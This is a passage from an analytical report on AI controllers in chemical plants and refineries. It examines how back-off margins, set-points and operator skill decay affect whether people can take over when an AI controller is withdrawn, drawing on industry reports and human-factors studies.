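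Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit. It reports initial results, published before a detailed evaluation was complete, that the plant uses 10–15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, and that operators intervene by hand much less often. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeats these results as preliminary and adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed intact.

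Neither account describes a fallback controller or gives the number of manual interventions before and after AI control. Operators must have been intervening fairly often for that number to drop significantly, so the older automation presumably handled much of the control and people corrected it. If that automation is still in place and someone keeps it tuned, Fadhili has a better fallback than Yokkaichi.

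When a plant uses several agents, operators might want to withdraw one and keep the rest. The remaining agents would then have to work alongside a person or a PID loop, although they had learned to work alongside another agent. The phased introduction is somewhat reassuring, because the first agents must have run for a time while older methods controlled the rest of the unit. But if Yokogawa retrained those agents when it added the later ones, the plant may no longer be able to return to that arrangement.

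The reported savings show roughly how much more steam each plant would use if it went back to its earlier performance. Fadhili would use 11–18% more. Yokkaichi would use about two thirds more, but only of the steam that maintains the level in one column. The extra steam may well cost more at Fadhili, because a gas plant's amine system uses far more of it. Either plant could presumably afford the extra steam for a day. Lost output or an operator's mistake could cost enough to make withdrawing the AI controller impractical, but the companies haven't reported those costs.

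### Systems that only advise

In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa distinguishes three ways to use AI in plant control. The AI can control the valves directly, as FKDPP does. It can enter set-points for conventional control loops, which then move the valves. Or it can suggest set-points to a person, who decides whether to use them. Most of the industrial AI that companies announced in late 2026 either advises people in this way or does work even less directly connected to the valves.

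Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, also distils hydrocarbons closely related to butadiene. In November 2026, it announced that AI models were in live use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations that engineers ran in advance, so they can recommend operating conditions within seconds when the feed changes. Chemical Processing reports that average daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. The figure comes from a before-and-after comparison by Evonik's own researchers, so other changes at the plant may have contributed.

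Evonik's operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. If the dashboard failed, they would still be running the same control loops, and the plant would lose at most the 6%. Advice can create dependence more slowly, if operators stop working out the settings for themselves, but the process never suddenly needs someone to take over.

This protection may be temporary. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the models' results to its control systems, and Yokkaichi went from recommendations to direct control after six months. An advisory system can be the first stage of a controller, and it is easiest to test how well people manage without the system at that stage. Evonik could do this by switching off its dashboard for a week and comparing steam costs.

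Other suppliers are selling a mixture of advice and limited action:

- Honeywell's Forge Cognition offers manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and operators can override it at any time, according to Trend. Its pilots are in buildings, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore. Honeywell also plans to install an AI platform at Dangote's refinery in Nigeria, where it would identify production constraints and support operating decisions.
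- Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents that will "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, while staff keep control of critical decisions, as Chemical Processing reports. The first uses are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy.
- Emerson's new agents carry out tasks that a user gives them in simulation and refinery-planning software, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026). They help engineers and planners and don't run the plant.

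With a manual mode like Honeywell's, operators can take control back from the software, but they may not be able to do its work themselves. That is harmless in a shopping mall, where the food court might get too warm, but could be much more serious on a distillation column.

Some people in the industry say outright that plants are withholding authority from AI. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that fully autonomous operation remains a long-term vision and that human operators should retain the final say. In Finland, the IT company Advania surveyed the market for industrial networks and found that AI has very little independence in managing them. Its head of networks, Timo Lindfors, told ETN that he knew of no Finnish industrial environment where AI changes the network without human approval. The survey and his remark concern the computer networks that connect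 machines, so they are only indirect evidence about who controls the process.

Lindfors wants an AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. This is a good rule for a network, where restoring the old settings usually restores the old behaviour. It works less well for a column, because the liquid doesn't immediately return to where it was when a valve is reset. Lindfors also expects companies to loosen the restrictions as the AI proves itself, so today's restrictions are a poor guide to how much authority AI will have in five years.

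A plant can also give up manual options before it gives AI any authority. Koch's main example is Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas development due to start production in 2027. Its operators will work from a control room onshore in Stavanger, and two of its three platforms will normally have nobody on board. The AI that Siemens Energy and the owner, Aker BP, are developing for it will at first give alerts and recommendations. If the AI later takes control and then has to stop, people will still be able to run the platforms remotely, but they usually won't be on those two platforms to operate equipment by hand.

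Direct control is also becoming easier to buy. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would come as standard in CENTUM R7.02, the version of its control system on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the AI runs inside the field controller, which also runs the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens like a PID loop. AI agents write and publish that site's articles without human review, so the technical details need some caution.

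Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, by the same account. Few of them probably have the new version yet, and plants may leave a standard function unused for years. But a plant that once needed an 18-month project to put AI on one column may soon be able to put it on a dozen. If each saved as much labour as the Yokkaichi controller was expected to, a dozen would save about three quarters of a round-the-clock post, and a manager might reasonably cut that post. A fault in the shared system could then force a shift with one fewer person to take over the AI's work on all twelve columns at once.

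### What is known about fallbacks and dependence

There is no documented case of a plant trying to stop using its AI controller and failing. There is also no published trial in which one of these plants withdrew its controller during normal production and measured the effect. Companies announce how long an AI has run without operators taking over. A long run is evidence that the controller works, but it also means that nobody has tested running the plant any other way during that time.

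The Yokkaichi column could probably still run without FKDPP. Only two of its valves are under AI control, operators ran it by hand until 2022, and some of them may still be on shift. Running it by hand would take more steam and more of their attention. The Kawasaki crude unit is harder to judge because much depends on conventional controls that ENEOS hasn't described.

| Plant | What the AI controls | Previous method | Known fallback | Evidence of dependence |
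|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi: butadiene column | Two valves, directly | Operators set both valves by hand | Manual control; an earlier AI model if a new one fails | Indirect: over four years of routine use, and no word on manual practice |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki: butadiene extraction unit | The unit's operation, directly | Experienced operators; role of conventional control unclear | No public description | Indirect: the company wants operation that doesn't rely on human skill |
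| ENEOS, Kawasaki: crude distillation unit | 13 valves, directly | Experienced operators; role of conventional control unclear | No public description | Indirect: same aim, with more valves and other units downstream |
| Aramco, Fadhili: acid gas removal | The core process, directly, through several agents | Probably conventional control with frequent manual corrections | No public description; interlocks can stop the unit | None so far: fewer manual interventions, but only early results |
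| Evonik, Marl and Antwerp | Nothing directly; it recommends settings | Operators, with slower simulations | Operators continue without the advice | None |

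## Why does running closer to the limits make it harder for people to take over?

The savings companies report from AI control are mostly in steam and other utilities. Operators can give up a steam saving by opening a valve wider. Better control can also earn money by letting a plant run closer to its operating limits. If the controller stops while the plant is running that way, the operators who take over have less room for error and less time to correct mistakes.

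### How steadier control earns money

Hans Heinz Eder, a control consultant who worked at Exxon for more than 20 years, explains the method in Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control*, using the example of a furnace that heats the feed to a reactor. The reaction goes better at higher temperatures, but the furnace tubes can only take so much heat. Because the temperature fluctuates, the plant keeps the set-point below the tubes' limit by a margin called the back-off. A better controller reduces the fluctuations, so the plant can raise the set-point. Eder calls this "squeeze and shift" and says that improvements of 5% in quality, yield or utility consumption are common.

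A simple formula links the back-off to the fluctuations:

set-point = limit − k·σ

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the variable fluctuates around its average, and k is the number of standard deviations the plant keeps as a margin. For a lower limit, such as a minimum purity, the plant adds k·σ instead. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the variable is beyond the limit about 2.3% of the time when k is 2 and about 0.13% of the time when k is 3.

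Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, describe how engineers use this relationship to predict the financial gain from a new controller. In the most common method for product quality, engineers assume that the plant will cross the limit just as often as before, and calculate how far the average can move toward it. They typically assume that advanced control will cut the fluctuations by half.

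Plants were running closer to their limits long before they had AI. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, refineries and petrochemical plants have thousands of model predictive controllers, whose benefits come directly from holding the process at its most profitable constraints. Most installations pay for themselves within months.

Muske and Finegan also measured the effect on a real column that separated ethanol from water. The product had to be at least 74% ethanol by weight. When operators adjusted the composition by hand, purity averaged 79.8% and σ was 2.5 percentage points. Under improved automatic control, purity averaged 74.5% and σ was 0.26. The product fell below the limit about 4% of the time in both cases, but the back-off shrank from nearly six points to about half a point.

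If operators had gone back to manual control without raising the target, about 41% of the readings would have been below the limit, assuming a normal distribution. This figure is rough because the manual readings clustered around two values instead of one. The comparison also makes the new system look better than it should, because the column's pressure controller was poorly tuned during the manual period. The data are limited too, since one period lasted only four hours and the other 90 minutes. Falling below this limit makes the ethanol too weak, which is a nuisance but less serious than overheating a furnace tube, which can burst.

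Designers of AI controllers face the same trade-off. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) and *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) both add safety margins, called back-offs, to a learning controller's limits. Large back-offs keep the process within its limits but reduce performance, so the first paper sets them at the minimum needed. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), which deals with antibody production, recommends adapting the margin to minimise the combined cost of crossing a limit and staying too far from it. A margin chosen this way suits the controller in use, but a person who took over would probably need a wider one.

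### The same set-point without the AI

In an illustrative example, a temperature has an upper limit of 100 degrees, and the plant keeps the set-point two standard deviations below it (k = 2). When operators control the temperature by hand, σ is 3 degrees, so the set-point is 94. Under an AI controller, σ is 1 degree, and the plant raises the set-point to 98. The temperature is above the limit about 2.3% of the time in both cases, so the plant runs four degrees hotter without crossing the limit more often.

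Now suppose the company withdraws the AI but leaves the set-point at 98. With σ back at 3, the remaining two degrees of back-off are only two thirds of a standard deviation, so the temperature is above the limit about 25% of the time. Over a 12-hour shift, that is about three hours instead of 16 minutes, although a protective trip might stop the process well before then. If the operators are out of practice and their σ is now 4, the temperature is above the limit even more often.

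A company can't avoid this just by choosing a larger k. With k at 4, the set-point is 96, and under AI control the temperature is above the limit about 0.003% of the time. If the AI is withdrawn and the set-point stays at 96, that rises to 9%. Whatever k the company chooses, it falls to a third of that value when the operators take over, because their fluctuations are three times as large.

People also have less time to take over. Suppose a cooling valve sticks and the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees a minute. It takes 12 minutes to reach the 100-degree limit from 94 degrees, but four from 98. If the temperature happens to be at 99 when the valve sticks, they have two minutes.

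The alarm also has to be set between the set-point and the limit. When the set-point is 94, an alarm at 97 gives operators six minutes' warning. Once the set-point is 98, that alarm would sound almost continuously, so the plant has to move it, perhaps to 99, which leaves two minutes. If operators then run the process by hand at 98, the temperature will be above 99 more than a third of the time, and they would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

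### How long do operators need?

Simulator experiments give some idea of whether four minutes is enough. Iqbal and Srinivasan, in *Simulator based performance metrics to estimate reliability of control room operators*, asked 128 students to run a simulated ethanol plant. The reactor's temperature sensor froze, so the automatic controller was responding to a false reading. The students had five minutes to work out what was wrong and bring the plant back within its limits. Only 32 of the 76 beginners (42%) managed it, compared with 28 of the 52 students who had used the simulator before (54%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

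About half the participants therefore failed with five minutes available, while the operators in the example have only two minutes after the alarm at the higher set-point. Professional operators should do better than students, though they also have far more equipment to watch. At the old set-point, the operators had only six minutes after the alarm, so they didn't have much time to spare even before the AI was installed.

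A person may be able to gain time without finding the fault. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant in which parts of the automatic control failed. In the hardest of three scenarios, the cooling problem could be fixed only out in the plant. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time the researchers assumed a field operator would need to repair the cooling. If a repair takes that long, neither four minutes nor 12 is enough unless someone slows the drift.

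Amazu and colleagues also gave one group an AI assistant that detected the fault early and suggested what to do. These participants reacted and recovered faster in the two easier scenarios, but the assistant made little difference in the hardest one, which set off a flood of alarms. A second AI may therefore not make up for the time operators lose when a plant runs closer to its limits.

Withdrawing the AI controller may affect several variables at once, and because each set-point is close to its limit, operators may face a flood of alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes an experiment at Louisiana State University in which students responded to alarms on a pipeline simulator. They responded as quickly with ten alarms in ten minutes as with one, but significantly more slowly with 20.

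These experiments all start with an event that operators don't expect. In a planned hand-back, operators know when they will take control and can prepare, including by moving the set-point beforehand.

### Retreat before the hand-back

In the example, the AI would lower the set-point from 98 to 94 while still holding σ at 1. At 0.1 degrees a minute, this takes 40 minutes, and the temperature moves away from the limit throughout. The operators then take over with their old back-off of six degrees and their old 12 minutes.

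As long as people run the process, the plant loses the four degrees that the AI had gained. If each degree is worth $500 an hour, a day at 94 degrees costs $48,000, which is part of the withdrawal cost.

Lowering the set-point before a handover also requires a working controller and enough time. If the AI has crashed, an operator has to lower the set-point by hand, starting at 98 with four minutes in reserve. If staff want to withdraw the AI because they no longer trust it, they have to decide whether to let it make this last delicate change first. The safest way to hand back control is therefore most likely to be available when taking over is least urgent.

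At American nuclear plants, the size of one operating margin depends on the accuracy of a flowmeter. A reactor's licence limits its thermal power, which operators calculate partly from the flow of feedwater. No flowmeter is exact, so the plant has to allow for error. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lets plants with more accurate instruments apply to raise their licensed power by up to 2%.

The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska received permission in January 2004 to raise its power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Before the plant used the increase, Westinghouse warned that the new flowmeter might not be accurate enough. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner asked for the old limit back on 7 May, and the regulator agreed a week later. *Measurement Uncertainty Recapture (MUR) Services*, a GSE Solutions page advertising help with such upgrades, reports that other plants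 have had to reduce power because of instrument failures.

These plants gave up a margin for measurement error, whereas the furnace in Eder's example needs one for fluctuations. A plant with a failed flowmeter can presumably still reduce power, because other equipment moves the control rods. But when an AI controller fails, the plant loses the equipment that would have moved it back from its limits.

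### Which margins can a plant get back?

A plant can usually move a set-point back within hours, but it also has to restore the old alarm settings and tell the operators of the next unit to expect different material. If the sales department has already promised customers the extra output, moving the set-point back is still physically easy but breaks a contract.

Removed equipment takes much longer to put back. Many plants have buffer tanks between units, so that one unit can run unevenly or stop for a while without affecting the next. Suppose one unit sends 60 cubic metres an hour to the next, and the tank between them contains 30 cubic metres. If the first unit stops, the second can run for another half hour. Under an AI controller that keeps the flow steady, the level in the tank may hardly ever change, and the tank starts to look like a waste of space. If the company removes it, or leaves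 it out of the next plant, operators who take over have to match the flows of the two units from the first minute. To get the half hour back, the company has to buy and install a tank, perhaps on land that now has something else on it.

Saving energy can create a similar problem. Eder notes that when one unit supplies heat to another, a correction in the first disturbs the second. The Yokkaichi column has this kind of link. A conventional boiler and waste heat from other processes both heat the column, and the supply of waste heat varies, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

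Yokogawa and ENEOS attribute the steam saving to better use of that waste heat, and they haven't reported moving any set-point closer to a limit. But an operator who can't predict the next dip in waste heat may well keep some extra steam flowing as a precaution, which is also a back-off. With the existing boiler, the operator can restore that extra steam within minutes. If a company built its next column with a smaller boiler, sized for the AI's steam consumption, it would save money on the boiler, but its operators couldn't add the extra steam when they took over.

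### Processes that can't wait for a person

Handing control back to people is hardest when the process is unstable without active control. Any small deviation then keeps growing until something corrects it. Some chemical reactors behave this way because a higher temperature speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat.

A wider back-off gives less protection against this kind of growth than against a steady drift. Suppose the temperature is half a degree above the set-point and the deviation doubles every two minutes. With a set-point of 98, the temperature reaches the limit of 100 in four minutes. With a set-point of 94, it takes about seven minutes, so tripling the back-off less than doubles the time. The same back-off allowed 12 minutes for a steady drift.

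Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, made instability the subject of a 1989 lecture that he later published as *Respect the Unstable*. He wanted his colleagues to take three facts more seriously:

- Unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate.
- Their controllers are critical to operation. In an unstable aircraft, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die."
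- Control works only within a certain distance of the balance point. Valves, control rods and wing flaps have a limited range and speed, so beyond that distance no controller can bring the system back.

Designers accept these risks because instability can improve performance. A stable aeroplane needs a tail that pushes downwards to keep the nose level, which works against the wings and adds weight. Making the aircraft less stable reduces this penalty. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was designed to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. This made it highly unstable at lower speeds, where a deviation could double in about an eighth of a second.

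Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, and he didn't expect a pilot to manage it for long without automatic help. The aircraft's three digital control channels therefore had three simpler analogue channels as backup. The X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident, but the Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable, had accidents in 1989 and 1993 after oscillations in which its control surfaces couldn't move fast enough.

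The Airbus A320 also relies on computers, which carry the pilot's commands to the main control surfaces, but the aircraft itself is stable. If the computers fail during cruise, it can keep flying, and the crew can bring it down with a limited mechanical system. Stein adds that a complete failure just before touchdown could still be catastrophic.

For aircraft, he suggests that the control system should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. If we apply his figures very roughly to an operator who makes one correction a minute, a deviation should take at least a quarter of an hour to double. The Yokkaichi column must have been stable enough to manage by hand, since operators adjusted its valves only every 15 minutes or so. A plant designed for AI control from the start would never have been run by hand, and its owner might first learn how it behaves when run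 by people after the controller fails.

Even in an existing plant, changing a set-point can make a stable process unstable. Stein's example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. It was stable at its full thermal power of 3,200 megawatts, but at low power more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced still more steam. The operating rules prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts, but no equipment enforced them.

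In April 1986, before an electrical test, operators at Chernobyl held the reactor at 200 megawatts with far too few control rods in the core and disabled some of the automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed. Stein estimates that the power was doubling in less than half a second, too fast for the rods to stop it. He thinks the automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant if the operators hadn't been able to switch it off.

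The Chernobyl accident shows why a company needs to check whether a process remains controllable both at a new set-point and all the way back to the old one. The plant had no AI, though, and the operators hadn't moved the set-point to make money. If the design itself is unstable, as with the X-29, there may be no stable set-point to return to. The owner would then have to redesign the equipment or rely on another automatic controller.

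### Doesn't steadier control make plants safer?

It often does. Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* includes safe operating conditions and less damage to equipment among the benefits of better control. But it describes the chance to move the process to a more profitable operating point as the most valuable benefit, and a plant can't use the same degrees twice. In the example with a limit of 100, the AI makes four degrees available. The company can take them all as profit, keep them all as protection, or divide them:

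| Set-point | Time above the limit under AI | Time above the limit by hand | Time to the limit at 0.5 degrees a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Practically none | 2.3% | 12 minutes |
| 96 | 0.003% | 9% | 8 minutes |
| 97 | 0.13% | 16% | 6 minutes |
| 98 | 2.3% | 25% | 4 minutes |

With the set-point at 94, the AI makes the plant much safer, and operators can take over under the same conditions as before. At 98, the temperature crosses the limit as often as it did before the company bought the AI. The crossings are smaller while the AI works, averaging about 0.4 degrees above the limit, compared with 1.1 degrees under the old manual control. If operators take over without lowering the set-point, the average rises to 1.8 degrees.

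At the compromise set-point of 96, the temperature would spend less time above the limit over the whole year than it did before the AI, even if operators ran the process by hand for a fifth of the year. So a company that keeps half the gain as protection can fairly say that its plant has become safer on average. But nearly all the remaining crossings would happen while operators were in control, so they may not find that very reassuring.

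According to an article from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, control specialists reduce the variation, but operations staff are responsible for moving the set-point. In principle, this gives the people who would have to take over a chance to object to a change.

The company may have committed to using the margin before the controller is installed. Muske and Finegan note that companies commonly use estimates of the shift to justify investing in better control. If the business case assumed 98 and the operators insist on 96, the project earns half of what its sponsors promised. One estimation method, meant for plants that currently never cross the limit, allows the new controller to cross it for a specified share of the time. A plant that follows this method uses up more margin than the steadier control has provided.

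A steady temperature can also hide a process that is becoming harder to control. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues explain that gradual damage can make a control system fragile without anyone noticing, until a small disturbance causes a loss of control. Systems close to instability take longer to recover from small disturbances, and van Beers and colleagues showed in drones that this slowing can reveal the danger without a detailed model of the system. They think the method might work for reactors too.

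Plant staff can already look for a simpler sign in the record of valve movements. If the temperature is as steady as last year but the AI now moves the valve twice as much to keep it steady, an operator who takes over will probably find the job harder than they would expect from the temperature chart.

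## Do operators lose the ability to run the plant by hand?

That operator may also have become worse at the job since last year. No chart in the control room would show it, because while an AI controller runs the process, the plant only records how well the AI holds the temperature.

People lose skill when automation does their work for months or years, and their judgement seems to fade sooner than their ability to handle the controls. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, cockpits and clinics, so it is more reliable on whether control room operators lose skill than on how much they lose.

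### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, deals mainly with process plants. It points out that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away, but they still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those often include taking over when something goes wrong. The process probably needs unusual handling then, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has removed the easy daily work that kept operators in practice.

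Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the process to its target smoothly and quickly. When inexperienced operators ran it, the process swung back and forth around the target. The difference is partly skill in judging how far and when to move a valve, and these refinements fade most without use. A formerly skilled operator may therefore make the process swing as a beginner would.

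A skilled operator can move a valve about the right distance and move on to other work. One who is out of practice has to adjust the valve, wait for the readings and correct the adjustment, and the wait can be long on a slow distillation column. Each correction adds to the workload, and if the readings look wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged the valve.

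An operator can be unfit to take over from the AI controller for three reasons. They may have lost skills they once had (skill decay), never gained them because they joined after the controller arrived, or have the skills but not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour. A refresher course helps someone who has forgotten, and a newcomer needs the full training, but no course can tell an operator what the plant is doing at that moment. Researchers don't always separate these problems. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, for example, uses the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for both lost skill and lost awareness.

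### How fast does an unused skill fade?

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. The studies covered 8,719 people. Arthur's team measured the loss as

d = (average score after the gap − average score straight after training) / standard deviation of the scores

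so a negative d means that people got worse. Across all gaps, d averaged −0.95. For gaps of more than a year it was −1.27, although the paper's abstract gives −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, −1.27 means that the average person after such a gap does worse than about 90% of people did straight after training.

The figure for gaps of more than a year is based on only three results, covering 275 people. For gaps of up to a year, the loss didn't grow steadily with time. The average d was −1.01 after one to seven days but only −0.65 after one to three months. The studies used different tasks, so short and long gaps aren't closely comparable.

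A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, all about skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations with each month of disuse, and speed fell by 0.06. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. The accuracy figures are probably more relevant to the Yokkaichi column, whose operators had time to think about each move and needed to get it right.

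These numbers can't be converted into degrees, because the standard deviation in d measures how much people's scores differ from one another, while a plant's σ measures how much a temperature fluctuates over time. A loss of one standard deviation in a laboratory doesn't mean that σ on a furnace rises from 3 to 4.

Tracking, in which a person keeps correcting an error as it appears, is the nearest laboratory task to holding a set-point. The American research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised tracking for either one hour or eight. Researchers then tested them after gaps of between one day and two years. Students kept less of their skill after longer gaps. After two years, those with eight hours of practice did no better than those with one.

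An experienced operator has had far more than eight hours. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews that concluded that practising well beyond the point of competence is the best protection against forgetting. Their own data show little difference, but only 30 of the results included the necessary information, and those covered a narrow range of extra practice.

Laboratory studies, which supplied 88% of the results in the 1998 analysis, may exaggerate the loss in other ways too. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers 111 results from research more relevant to workplaces and gives an average d of only −0.38. It also reports no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the size of the loss, so nobody can yet calculate how many months an operator can safely go without practice.

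The type of task also matters. Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (−1.15), than for physical ones (−0.75). They also found a larger loss for continuous tasks (−1.04) than for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps (−0.71), the opposite of what they expected. If that held in a plant, a crew might remember the steps for shutting a column down better than how to keep it running. But this is weak evidence to plan around, because earlier studies had fairly consistently found the reverse.

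### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

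The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. When they flew the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed in seven. On autopilot they missed the speed in four of 48, a difference too small to mean much. They struggled more after abandoning a landing, when everything happens quickly. In that phase, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions and only two in the other.

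The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way with older radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots struggled to keep track of the route and work out what to do next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

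Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that warns of them. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. Five didn't look at the other altimeters, and those five and seven others drifted off their assigned altitude. When a fault made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 followed the reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them then set it off between four and 13 times before they sorted out the problem.

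An operator with a frozen temperature sensor has a similar problem. While still running the process, the operator has to remember to check other instruments that might explain the odd reading.

The experiment can't show how much these pilots had forgotten, because nobody had tested them before their years with automation, and there was no comparison group that had flown without it. Some may never have been good at diagnosing false airspeed readings. But the pattern matches a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. In that study, people learned to fly on instruments and then didn't fly for four months. They kept most of their handling skill but lost a significant part of the thinking that goes with it, including their memory for procedures.

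### Does recent practice help?

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This suggests that a plant shouldn't rely on an operator's 20 years in the control room if the operator hasn't controlled the valves manually in the last four. However, the pilots weren't assigned to fly more or less, so those who flew often may have differed in other ways.

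Practice has to resemble the problems it prepares people for. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to learn general strategies for working out what is wrong. In her view, a fairly primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast reactions requires an accurate one.

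People also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In another experiment that MITRE describes, with 538 students, those with more original training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old performance. This helps when operators take over the plant for a month, but less when a controller fails without warning, because their first attempt is then on the real plant. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers that a test with many attempts partly measures relearning, and so makes retention look better than it is.

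### Operators who never learned

When Bainbridge wrote in 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the first automated plants. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have. Newcomers can study the process in a classroom, but she thought they would understand and remember little of it without practical exercises.

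Suppose 20 operators have all run a column by hand, and two retire each year. If nobody teaches their replacements to do it, after four years eight of the 20 will never have done it. If one operator looks after the column on each shift, then on two shifts in five that person would have to learn to run it by hand during an emergency, even if the other 12 have forgotten nothing.

Casner and colleagues warn that the results of their pilot study assume pilots first mastered hand-flying, and may not hold if airlines cut that part of the training. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) have the same worry about people who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks while a user supervises. People who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skills to notice its mistakes.

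*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from writing on medical training. "Deskilling" is losing a skill through disuse, "never-skilling" is failing to acquire it at all, and "mis-skilling" is acquiring a flawed skill that passes for real learning. The paper is conceptual and has no data on operators, but mis-skilling seems possible on a distillation column. An operator who learned the Yokkaichi column by watching the AI controller might know an excellent technique that no human can carry out, because the AI adjusts both valves at once.

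### Taking over without knowing what the plant is doing

Even a well-practised operator needs time to catch up with the process before taking over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. By the time they took over, they knew the readings and had already made predictions and decisions about what would happen next. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little of this preparation.

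Even at the old set-point of 94 degrees, a stuck valve left operators 12 minutes, less than the 15 those manual operators allowed themselves. In a planned hand-back, though, operators could catch up while the AI lowers the set-point.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system that automated a navigation task, then let it fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The most likely cause was that they had gone from working through the task to watching the system's answers. The amount of control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. People have little time to forget a skill during an experiment like this, so it separates lost awareness from lost skill better than the pilot study does.

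One possible remedy is to leave people with part of the task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes this as a common assumption with little systematic research behind it, and the results so far are mixed. On the Yokkaichi column, the AI might control one valve and the operator the other. The operator would stay better informed, but the plant would probably lose some of the steam saving, which comes partly from the AI moving both valves together.

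Telling people to pay attention works badly. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't stay alert to rare events for more than about half an hour. In the 747 simulator, Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight roughly 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew on basic instruments without automatic guidance.

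Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the computer's work closely retain their own skills better. The study had only 16 people, and it is equally possible that some pilots were less careful, so they daydreamed more and made more mistakes.

Operators who watch closely may still miss a fault if the controller is compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that the trend may not become visible until the process is beyond control, and by then the valves may have little travel left.

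Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make such problems worse, because an agent can produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Users tire of approving requests and stop looking closely. "Oversight degrades the overseer," they write. Their position paper takes its evidence largely from writing, programming and medicine. A controller that moves two valves is much easier to follow than an agent that writes pages of text. If plants start using language models to propose set-points, as in the simulated column described earlier, operators could have to monitor the controller and also review the model's text.

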